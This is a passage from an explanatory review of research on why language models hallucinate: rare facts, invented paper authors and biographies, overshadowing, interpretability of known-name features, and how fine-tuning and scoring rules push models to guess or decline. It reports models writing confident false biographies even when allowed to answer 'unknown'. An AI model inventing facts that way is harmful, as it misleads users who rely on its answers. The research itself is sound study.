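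Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of singletons, which are training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With more singletons, the models more often found real materials that were missing from the training data. In a test on materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, both discoveries and hallucinations increased. Discoveries still rose with the share of singletons when the researchers held the number of different element combinations constant. This partly answers the worry about variety in Miao and Kearns's experiment, although the researchers counted discoveries in this comparison, not hallucinations.

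The criticism doesn't affect Theorem 1, which holds for any error-free training distribution. It does limit Theorem 3, which assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for birthplaces, as the example of the invented Bohdan Vrzalík shows. If the probabilities in that example correctly describe people with such names, a model that chooses birthplaces at random with those probabilities would be right about 13% of the time, far more often than if it guessed birthdays. A model that always answered Prague would be right 30% of the time.

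Patterns in the facts reduce errors but also produce stereotypes. Always answering Prague makes the model more accurate but uncalibrated, because it never names the other towns. Theorem 3 covers the extreme case in which the category doesn't help predict the answer. It therefore explains Kalai's three wrong dates much better than it explains why a model would call a French actor with an Italian-sounding name Italian.

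### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem applies to calibrated models, but DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, which can change calibration a good deal. In OpenAI's own tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore explains why a model would start out inventing dates, but not why DeepSeek-V3 still did so when told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing, an argument discussed in a later section.

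Kalai and Vempala warn in the introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that hallucination is not inevitable, though the title can suggest otherwise. OpenAI's preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up answers such as the chemical symbol for gold in a database, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

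Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid it by giving up calibration. They proved that within Kalai and Vempala's framework this works only if the model never produces a statement that is absent from its training data. Suppose that at most a million of a trillion unseen statements are true, and that nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Any unseen statement the model produces then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true, whether the model spreads its output over many such statements or always produces the same one.

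This does not contradict the database example, because the database only repeats what it contains. Das and Srivastava's result shows how much such a system gives up. But the result still relies on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which Uzunoglu and colleagues rejected for good reason. The framework also defines truth very narrowly. If the training text comes from Wikipedia, a statement that could not be found there counts as a hallucination even if it is correct. Das and Srivastava acknowledge this limitation and suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucinations even if the model keeps producing new statements.

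They also cite Wu and colleagues, who prove, without assuming that the model is calibrated, that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint names Xu and colleagues among those who call it inevitable. It also describes theoretical work which finds that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A chatbot that abstains whenever it is unsure will leave out some valid statements.

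OpenAI sells chatbots, so it has an interest in the view that they can be stopped from inventing facts. But its counterexample is sound, and "inevitable" is too strong for any system that is allowed to decline to answer. The counterexample doesn't show how well a general chatbot can decide when to decline. Unlike a database, which either has an entry for a person or doesn't, a language model has learned some names well, some badly and some only in part. OpenAI notes that a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Wang and colleagues' models had trouble with this kind of estimate when surnames strongly predicted birthplaces.

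## Paper authors and 4,685 names: how errors grow with rarity

In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered factual questions more accurately when more training documents dealt with the subject. Around the same time, Mallen and colleagues found that models did poorly on questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had few readers.

Scholarly references are a good test of how far this goes, because chatbots often invent them even though few should appear only once in the training data. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked for the authors. None of the models could search the web. The papers came from eight sciences and 13 citation bands, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096. All appeared in 2019 or earlier, well before the models' training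 ended.

### Citations and wrong names

Companies keep their training text secret, so citations stand in here for mentions in it. As a check, Zhong and colleagues searched an open collection of training text for the titles and first authors of about 6,000 papers. Papers with 0–2 citations averaged 0.02 matches, and those with more than 4,096 citations averaged 661. Matches clearly rise with citations, but the counts are unreliable because the search finds only exact wording. When the researchers capitalised every word of the titles, the average for the most-cited papers fell from 661 to 18. The search therefore can't show which papers are true singletons.

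The error rate compares the list of true authors with the model's list. It is the number of names on only one list divided by the number of different names across both lists. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla wrote a paper, and the model answers Anna, Ben, David and Eva. The lists contain five different names, and three of them (Carla, David and Eva) are on only one list, so the error rate is 3/5, or 60%. An answer with no correct names has an error rate of 100%.

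For papers with 0–2 citations, all three models had error rates above 98%. For the most-cited papers, the rate was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%, after controlling for field, year, title length and number of authors. The error rate counts both missing and invented names, but the share of names in the answers that were invented follows nearly the same curve, falling from 98.1% to 23.9% as citations rise, averaged over the three models.

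The error rate is surprisingly high in the middle of the curve. Papers with 129–256 citations are among the most-cited 5%, and many other texts must have mentioned them, yet 85.5% of the names the models gave were wrong. Most of the names were correct only for papers with more than about 2,000 citations, while the median paper in the full collection of 1.92 million has seven.

Facts seen exactly once are therefore only a small part of the problem with references. A list of authors is harder to learn than a birthday, and many citing articles name only the first author, followed by "et al." The results fit this explanation, since among GPT-4o's answers with at least one correct name, the share of authors it missed rose from 41.7% for first authors to 70.5% for tenth authors.

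### A prompt with no way to decline

The prompt limited answers to a list of names, as in all six of its worked examples, and didn't mention "unknown" as a possible answer. A model with no information about a paper could hardly avoid inventing authors, so the 98% figure shows how little the models could produce from memory, not how often a chatbot would volunteer false names to a user.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that two results limit the concern. One is that invented names become more common at the same rate as missing ones. This is expected, because a model that has to answer will invent names to replace those it can't give. The result doesn't show how often the model would have declined if it could.

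Their other argument rests on a multiple-choice test in which GPT-4o had to pick each paper's real author list from four options. The false lists contained random authors from the same field. For papers with 0–2 citations, the model scored 78.9% on a scale where guessing gives zero, although the names it gave without options had almost no overlap with the real lists. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model usually stores some information about the authors but fails to retrieve it.

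A good guesser could also do well on this test. Real co-authors often share a country or a speciality, and four random chemists usually don't. The researchers therefore made two harder versions. In one, each false list was the real list with one name replaced by a random author from the field. In the other, they kept the first author and replaced one of the others with somebody who had worked with the first author on another paper. (For papers with a single author, the false answers were three of that author's collaborators.)

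The table gives GPT-4o's results for five of the 13 bands. The second column is the overlap between its open answers and the true lists, and the other columns are multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing.

| Citations | Open answers | Random authors | One random name | One collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
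| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Over 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

The collaborator version is the most convincing, since its false lists look like real teams. But both harder versions may reveal the answer. Suppose the real authors are A, B and C, and the false lists are XBC, AYC and ABZ. Each real name is on three of the four lists and each false name is on only one, so anybody could pick the real list without knowing the paper. This works whenever the false lists replace different authors. GPT-4o may not have used this clue, but its nearly unchanged score in the version with one random name is weak evidence of knowledge. Papers with one or two authors avoid the problem in the collaborator version, so scoring them separately would be a better test.

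The contrast between missing knowledge and failed retrieval may also be less sharp than it looks. In an invented example, a little-known chemist starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 of being named as the author of any given chemistry paper, and a faint trace in the training text makes the name fifty times as probable for the right paper. If the model must choose between the right name and three equally obscure ones, the right name has a probability of 50/53, or 94%. In an open answer it has a probability of 1 in 2,000, so the model will almost certainly write some other name. The same weak evidence would then produce a high score when the model chooses from a list and near-total failure when it answers freely.

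### What the invented lists have in common

If a model falls back on the category when it knows little about a paper, its answer should look like a typical author list for the field. The lengths of the lists fit this prediction. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. They gave an average of 3.1 names for single-author papers in medicine, where the average paper in the sample has about five authors, and 2.1 in mathematics, where the average is about two.

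Zhong and colleagues also used software to sort surnames into 12 ethnic groups. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the author names in the full collection and 17.3% of the invented ones, and the shares for the other groups were about as close. We would expect this if the models drew names from the general population of scientists. It doesn't show whether the models chose names to fit each paper, for example by giving Japanese names to a study of Japanese hospitals.

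The match is looser when each distinct name counts only once. By that count, English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the invented names as in the collection, and Korean names 1.4 to 1.8 times. Russian names were about two thirds as common. The models apparently use a narrower range of names for some groups than appears in the scientific literature. Surnames are a rough guide to ethnicity, though, so small differences between groups mean little.

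### Signs of rarity before the first name

Zhong and colleagues also recorded the activations of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, at the last token of the question. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A linear formula based on these numbers explained about 60% of the variation in the papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), while a formula based on the wording of the title explained only 13%. The activations therefore contained information about how well known a paper was before the models wrote any names.

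To test whether this information affects the answers, the researchers took 50 papers that each model normally handled well and shifted the model's activations away from the pattern typical of correct answers. Qwen's error rate rose from 10% to 70%, while random shifts of the same size raised it to at most 48%. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction didn't help the models name authors they had failed to name before. A model might be able to use this kind of signal to detect that it is about to guess, but not to recover the missing names. The prompt in this experiment gave the models no way to act on such a signal.

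### NameRank: 36 models that could answer "unknown"

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, about 4,685 people and artefacts, such as software tools, datasets and papers. Each question gave a name and a short description, for example a professor's university and field. Li and Shi told each model to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the name.

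Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that was not in the question and was hard to guess. The NameRank score is the share of the 36 models that earned credit, so a score of 0.12 means about four models recognised the name. Li and Shi ran the same test on 45 fictional people, artefacts and papers. The fictional people and artefacts scored 0.02 or less. Four fictional papers averaged 0.06, because a descriptive title makes it easier to guess something true.

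Winners of the Turing Award, the Fields Medal and the Nobel Prize in Physics scored above 0.95. Named machine-learning methods scored 0.92, computer science professors 0.55, and ordinary researchers 0.40. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, scored 0.12. People credited on the GPT-5 safety report scored 0.09, hardly more than the fictional papers.

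Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people mainly through the named things they have made. The programmer Jiayi Weng scored 0.22 and his software library Tianshou 0.78. Among ordinary researchers, citations explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores. An accomplished person can therefore be rare in a model's training data, because winning a medal or appearing on a long list of contributors produces little text about them.

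An answer of "unknown" and a false biography both score zero, so a low score doesn't mean that the models invented anything. Li and Shi also report refusals for the study's questions about 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, which allows a rough estimate of errors. For the tenth of events with the fewest Wikipedia readers, 61% of answers earned credit, 12% were refusals, and the remaining 27% contained no verified fact. For the most-read tenth, that last share was 4%. Some of these answers were probably vague rather than false. Answers with no verified fact were almost seven times as common for the least-read events, even though every model could have replied "unknown".

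Given this option, some models often declined, while others wrote a confident biography for every name, however obscure. Smaller models with downloadable weights were more prone to inventing facts about the fictional names, while the leading models almost always declined to answer. Since all 36 models received the same instructions and names, rarity alone can't explain why some invented facts and others declined. Differences in post-training are a likely cause.

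### Asking models whom they know

Li and Shi also tested whether asking a model whom it knows gives a reliable answer. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro thousands of pairs of names and asked each model which of the two it knew more about. The models' rankings agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.90. But among the names a model knew, its ranking was almost unrelated to how well it had answered questions about them. Li and Shi conclude that such reports reflect how famous a name is in general rather than what the particular model knows.

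The evidence that the reports track fame is good, but the comparison with each model's own answers is weaker than it seems because it uses a score for how much of a reference text an answer covered. Li and Shi note that this score depends on the reference text and doesn't measure depth of knowledge across different subjects.

The models were much better at the simpler task of telling known names from unknown ones. In 684 pairs of a fictional name and one the model knew, a model preferred the fictional name only once. When a model knew one of two names and not the other, it chose the right one in 63–74% of cases and the wrong one in 9–14%, and it mostly declined to choose in the rest. A model's report that it knows nothing about either name may therefore be useful, even if its ranking of familiar names is not.

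### Shared names, and the names of men and women

The number of times a name appears in the training text can overstate the evidence about any one person. If "Wei Zhang" appears 10,000 times but refers to a thousand different people, the average Wei Zhang has only ten mentions. The model also has to learn which facts are about the same person, which it can't tell from the name alone. It may answer with a true fact about the wrong Wei Zhang, or combine several people into one.

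An earlier study by Li, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), found that language models recognized computer scientists about half as well when they had common East Asian surnames. Shared names may explain this, since a few surnames cover a large part of the Chinese and Korean populations, and Chinese names written with different characters can become identical in the Latin alphabet.

But some of the effect may come from a lack of English text about researchers in East Asia. In the NameRank study, computer science professors in the United States scored 0.64 and those in China 0.33, although the figure for China is based on only eight people. The language of the question seems to matter little. When Li and Shi translated the questions for 240 of the names into Chinese, no group's average score changed by more than 0.04.

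Common names also make invented biographies harder to detect. Li and Shi compared their judge with a cheaper method, which measures an answer's similarity to a reference text. Answers that earned credit had an average similarity of 0.88, but answers without a verified fact still averaged 0.80. The method failed worst on confident, entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. These resemble the true biographies because they describe a typical career in the right field.

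The experiment on paper authors may have missed some errors of this kind, because Zhong and colleagues counted a name as correct if the surname and first initial matched. An invented Wei Zhang could therefore be counted as correct when the real author was Wen Zhang.

Li and Shi also compared names typical of men with names typical of women. Among computer science professors, the men's names scored 0.085 higher, a difference of about three models out of 36. The gaps in two smaller groups of researchers were 0.025 and 0.055, and either could easily be due to chance. Li and Shi left out most East Asian names because the software that inferred gender from first names could not classify them. They compared simple averages, so differences in seniority or citations could explain part of the gap. The larger gaps among actors and athletes probably reflect how famous the sampled people were.

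### Long answers about rivers, disasters and cars

Places share names too. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Chronicles of RIDIC* that English Wikipedia had articles on eight different Colorado Rivers in September 2025. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 each of rivers, natural disasters and car models, grouped as popular, middling or rare by how many readers their Wikipedia pages had. They asked GPT-5 and two much smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write about each item. Software then split every answer into statements and checked them against Wikipedia.

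Wikipedia supported 74% of GPT-5's statements about popular rivers and 50% of those about rare ones. For disasters the figure fell from 88% to 63%, and for cars from 77% to 63%. Llama did worse, falling from 58% to 25% for rivers. Yet the answers about rare subjects were almost as detailed. GPT-5 averaged 30 statements about a popular river and 27 about a rare one. Readers therefore can't use the amount of detail to judge how much the model knows.

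Wikipedia's articles on rare rivers are often short, so the software may have marked some true statements as unsupported. When Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia search results to the evidence, GPT-5's figures for rivers changed to 66% and 53%, and the gap shrank from 24 points to 13. Part of the gap depends on what evidence the software has.

River lengths are easier to check. Llama's figures were off by about 7% on average for popular rivers and 63% for rare ones, while GPT-5's error rose from 10% to 17%. GPT-5 gave lengths for 420 of the rare rivers and Llama for 496, so GPT-5 may have left out some of its less certain figures. The reference data also has errors. Wikidata, the researchers' source for the lengths, listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

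Braslavski and colleagues also counted how many different words the answers contained. For rivers and disasters, answers about rare subjects used fewer different words than the same amount of text about popular ones. The researchers found almost no such difference for cars. We would expect the smaller vocabulary if a model with little information about a particular earthquake described a typical earthquake instead. It could also be smaller because rare earthquakes really are more alike.

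### When the model knows the facts and still gets it wrong

These results suggest that a model learns more about a subject, and makes fewer errors about it, when the training text mentions it more often. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that frequency is only part of the explanation. Its Scientist QA test contains 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that could fit both, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

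With only the two names to choose from, the models had error rates from 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 37.2% (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning). Gemini's low rate is hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped write the questions. When Hu and colleagues included both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore handle the wording of the questions, including the negations, if they were given the facts.

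Claude Sonnet 4.6 made many of its errors even though it could supply the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues asked it separately about the facts needed to rule out the wrong scientist and confirm the right one. When set to reason only briefly, it answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. With more reasoning, its overall error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, perhaps because the extra steps let it retrieve the facts before choosing.

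Hu and colleagues found that, in every model and setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For Claude with brief reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. A preference for famous names would produce the opposite pattern, so it doesn't explain these mistakes. Models can probably rule out famous scientists more easily because they know more about them. If so, rarity still causes errors, by making the wrong scientist harder to rule out.

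Giving a model the facts may not remove every effect of rarity. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to turn lists of facts into sentences. The models were almost always less certain of their wording when the facts concerned rare people or things. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, since an unusual name is hard to predict token by token even when the rest of the sentence is easy.

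Hu and colleagues blame particular associations for the errors in Scientist QA. "Special relativity" is so strongly linked to Einstein that the link can outweigh the word "not". They describe this with a model of two competing associations, one leading to the correct answer and the other to a tempting wrong one. Under their assumptions, the probabilities of the two answers are related roughly as follows:

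P(wrong answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ frequency of the tempting association / frequency of the correct one

If the tempting association appeared 5,000 times in the training text and the correct one 500 times, the wrong answer would be at least ten times as probable. The formula assumes that the prompt favours neither answer. This is a strong assumption, because each question includes a fact meant to favour the correct one. Hu and colleagues also couldn't count the associations in the models' training text, so the experiment doesn't test the formula directly.

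Other researchers call a similar effect "knowledge overshadowing". Li and Shi cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge. The answer about Sarita Adve fits this description, since the model named computing's main professional body although it had probably seen the correct academy in training. On this view, errors depend both on how often a fact appears and on how common it is relative to competing associations. A model may correctly recall a fact with fifty mentions if there is no competing association, but still get it wrong if a competing association has five thousand.

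## Michael Batkin: how a model recognises a name, and how that fails

All 36 models that Li and Shi tested could answer "unknown", yet some wrote a biography for almost every name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it declines to answer. Its main example is an invented name, Michael Batkin.

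Claude completed the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the same model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Post-training had taught Claude to decline when acting as an assistant, but it still guessed when continuing a text.

### Features and steering

Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it helps to represent many unrelated things. Patterns across the whole list, which researchers call directions, are easier to interpret. A direction is a fixed mixture of the numbers, as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east. One direction might be present whenever a text is about basketball, and another whenever somebody apologises.

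To find these directions, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, each *a* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate copies and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. The directions in the dictionary often correspond to recognisable concepts, or features. Researchers name a feature by reading texts in which it is active, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation.

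Steering is a way to test what a feature does. While the model is running, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations:

new activations = activations + α × *d*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If the answer changes as the label suggests, the feature probably helps to produce such answers rather than merely accompanying them.

Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, which has 30 million features and stands in for part of Claude. For each prompt, they used it to diagram which features strengthened or weakened others. They then checked the diagram by steering Claude itself.

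### Declining by default

In the chat about Batkin, features related to sport pushed Claude towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, so they seem to be on by default at the start of any reply. "Unknown name" features add to the push towards an apology, and they also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

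A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features specific to him. These activate more general features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". On this account, Claude declines to answer unless something familiar prevents it, so it doesn't have to detect that Batkin is unknown.

The results of the steering experiments were mostly consistent with this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The report's hypothesis predicts this when a name carries almost no information, because the only category then comes from the question, and that category includes many sports. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical"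 or "Underspecified".

However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer about Jordan. The steering also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take both results as signs that they found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter. The tracing is good evidence that Claude has this switch, but it can't show how many of Claude's refusals and inventions depend on it.

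### Andrej Karpathy and the missing paper

Andrej Karpathy is a well-known researcher in deep learning, the branch of AI that produced language models. When the researchers asked Claude to name one of his papers, it chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not co-write it. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

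Several of the "known name" and "known answer" features from the question about Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, while none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the default, even though Claude couldn't recall the title of one of his papers. Once it started answering, Claude gave a title that suited a deep-learning researcher. When they suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

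That last experiment shows that the features can prevent a refusal, but not that their weak natural activity prevented this one. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it accounts for an error that rarity alone does not. Claude probably saw Karpathy's name very often in training. It recognised him, lacked or failed to retrieve one fact about him, and filled the gap with something typical of his field.

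Kalai's birthday may be a similar case. He has published a lot, so DeepSeek-V3 may recognise his name without having learned when he was born. That would help explain why it gave three dates even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Holmen's case fits this account less well, because his name should have been unfamiliar. Perhaps the default was weak in the version of ChatGPT he used, or his earlier searches in the same chat had weakened it.

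### Known and unknown names in open models

Lindsey and colleagues were following up an earlier discovery in models that anyone can download. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected nearly 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked each model for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

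They then searched for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They scored each feature by the difference between the two rates, so a feature active for 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 75 points. To find features that worked for all four types of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types. The highest-ranked features were in the models' middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active for "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and another for the invented titles "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men".

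Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the second feature was simply reacting to improbable wording. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability of the token. They also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature was active for 53% of them in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. The "known" feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%. The "unknown" feature was therefore active more often than the "known" one in all three models, as it should be for new songs, but it was inactive for many of them. This may be partly because song titles often consist of ordinary phrases or repeat older titles.

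The researchers ran the steering experiments on the chat versions of the models, using 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Altering the model so that it could no longer use this direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, and not at all in Llama. So the evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity leads to refusal is much stronger than the evidence that a signal of familiarity leads to invention. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model.

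The researchers had found these directions in the base models, before any post-training, yet the directions affected refusals in the chat versions. Pretraining seems to produce the ability to recognise names, and post-training then seems to connect that ability to declining to answer.

The directions also influence how a model looks up facts. Early layers gather information about a person at the last token of the name. Later, components called attention heads copy the relevant part, such as a basketball player's team, to the place where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made these heads draw less on the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

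One example connects this mechanism to stereotyped outputs. When prompted for the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst, the smaller Gemma model gave "Berlin, Germany". Barnhorst was an American basketball player from Indianapolis, twice an NBA All-Star, with a German-looking surname. The answer resembles the guess of Prague for the invented Bohdan Vrzalík. With a little steering towards "unknown", the answer became just "Germany". With more, the output was a statement that the model had no access to such information. With more still, the output described him as a professional soccer player, so stronger steering did not make the answers steadily more cautious. This is a single name, and the researchers included it to illustrate steering strengths, not stereotypes. But it suggests that the same signal that prevents invented facts could also prevent guesses based on a surname.

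### How post-training teaches a model to guess or decline

Fine-tuning often trains a model to give answers it has no basis for. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer usually goes with unfamiliar questions. It then gives that kind of answer to any new unfamiliar question.

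They showed this with Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's probabilities came to 50% for B and 50% for C. Its guess reflected the unfamiliar training examples rather than the question. A model can therefore pick up a typical answer from fine-tuning as well as from the name's category.

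Researchers can use the same habit to teach a model to decline. Kang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it then gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training questions instead, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions alike.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model receives points for its answers. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one cost 3, and declining earned 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

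2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.6, so a model scores best on average by declining when it is less than 60% likely to be right. When declining also lost 3 points, guessing could never score worse than declining. As expected, the model learned to decline unfamiliar questions under the first scheme and to guess under the second.

### What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

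Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the damage from training a model to answer questions it couldn't answer before. They asked Google's PaLM 2 each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking 17 answers with each set. They called a fact "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right, and "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right with every set. Two categories covered the cases in between. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

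The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and these did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered other questions less accurately. When every training example was an unknown fact, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

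The relationship was roughly linear:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data.

Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" largely prevented the decline. Gekhman and colleagues report accuracy only for the questions that the model answered, but the shares of all test questions follow from their figures. These are the results when half of the training examples were unknown:

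| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Real answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling cut wrong answers by more than half but also reduced right answers by about 7 points. The model had apparently learned a useful but imprecise boundary between questions it could answer and questions it couldn't.

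Gekhman and colleagues concluded that learning new facts had taught the model to answer without knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) have since questioned this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They found the same decline in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak of 93%. They argue that the main cause is interference between similar names.

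To test this, they taught the model that invented places were in particular countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, but by at most 4 points when they were codes. Names that were partly code caused losses in between. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names looked more like real ones.

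Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store in which similar names overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer about Milan:

shift towards Greece for Milan ≈ learning rate × shift needed for Bergadena × overlap between the two names

If the names had no overlap, the shift would be zero. Real place names overlap a good deal, so thousands of small shifts can add up until Greece scores higher than Italy. It can take more of these shifts to change a fact the model is more confident about.

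Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This method penalises the model during fine-tuning if its probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only the model's attention layers. The model learned to answer in the right format and kept 93% of its well-known facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones.

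The results for codes don't entirely rule out a learned habit, because a model could learn to answer confidently about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing the same for names that look real. The study also counts only wrong answers to questions the model previously got right. It therefore explains why a fine-tuned model might misplace Milan, but it doesn't measure how often a model invents facts about a name it never knew, such as Michael Batkin.

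Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, provide further evidence that the old facts are still in the model. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, using seven mixtures of known and unknown facts, and looked for features whose activity rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. In models fine-tuned only on unknown facts, steering just one of these features restored some of the lost answers. A version fine-tuned on known facts could also give between 72% and 87% of the restored answers. New facts seem to have disrupted the model's access to old ones without erasing them. These models weren't trained to decline questions, though, so the experiment can't show whether new facts also weaken the switch that Lindsey and colleagues found.

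### Internal signals as a warning

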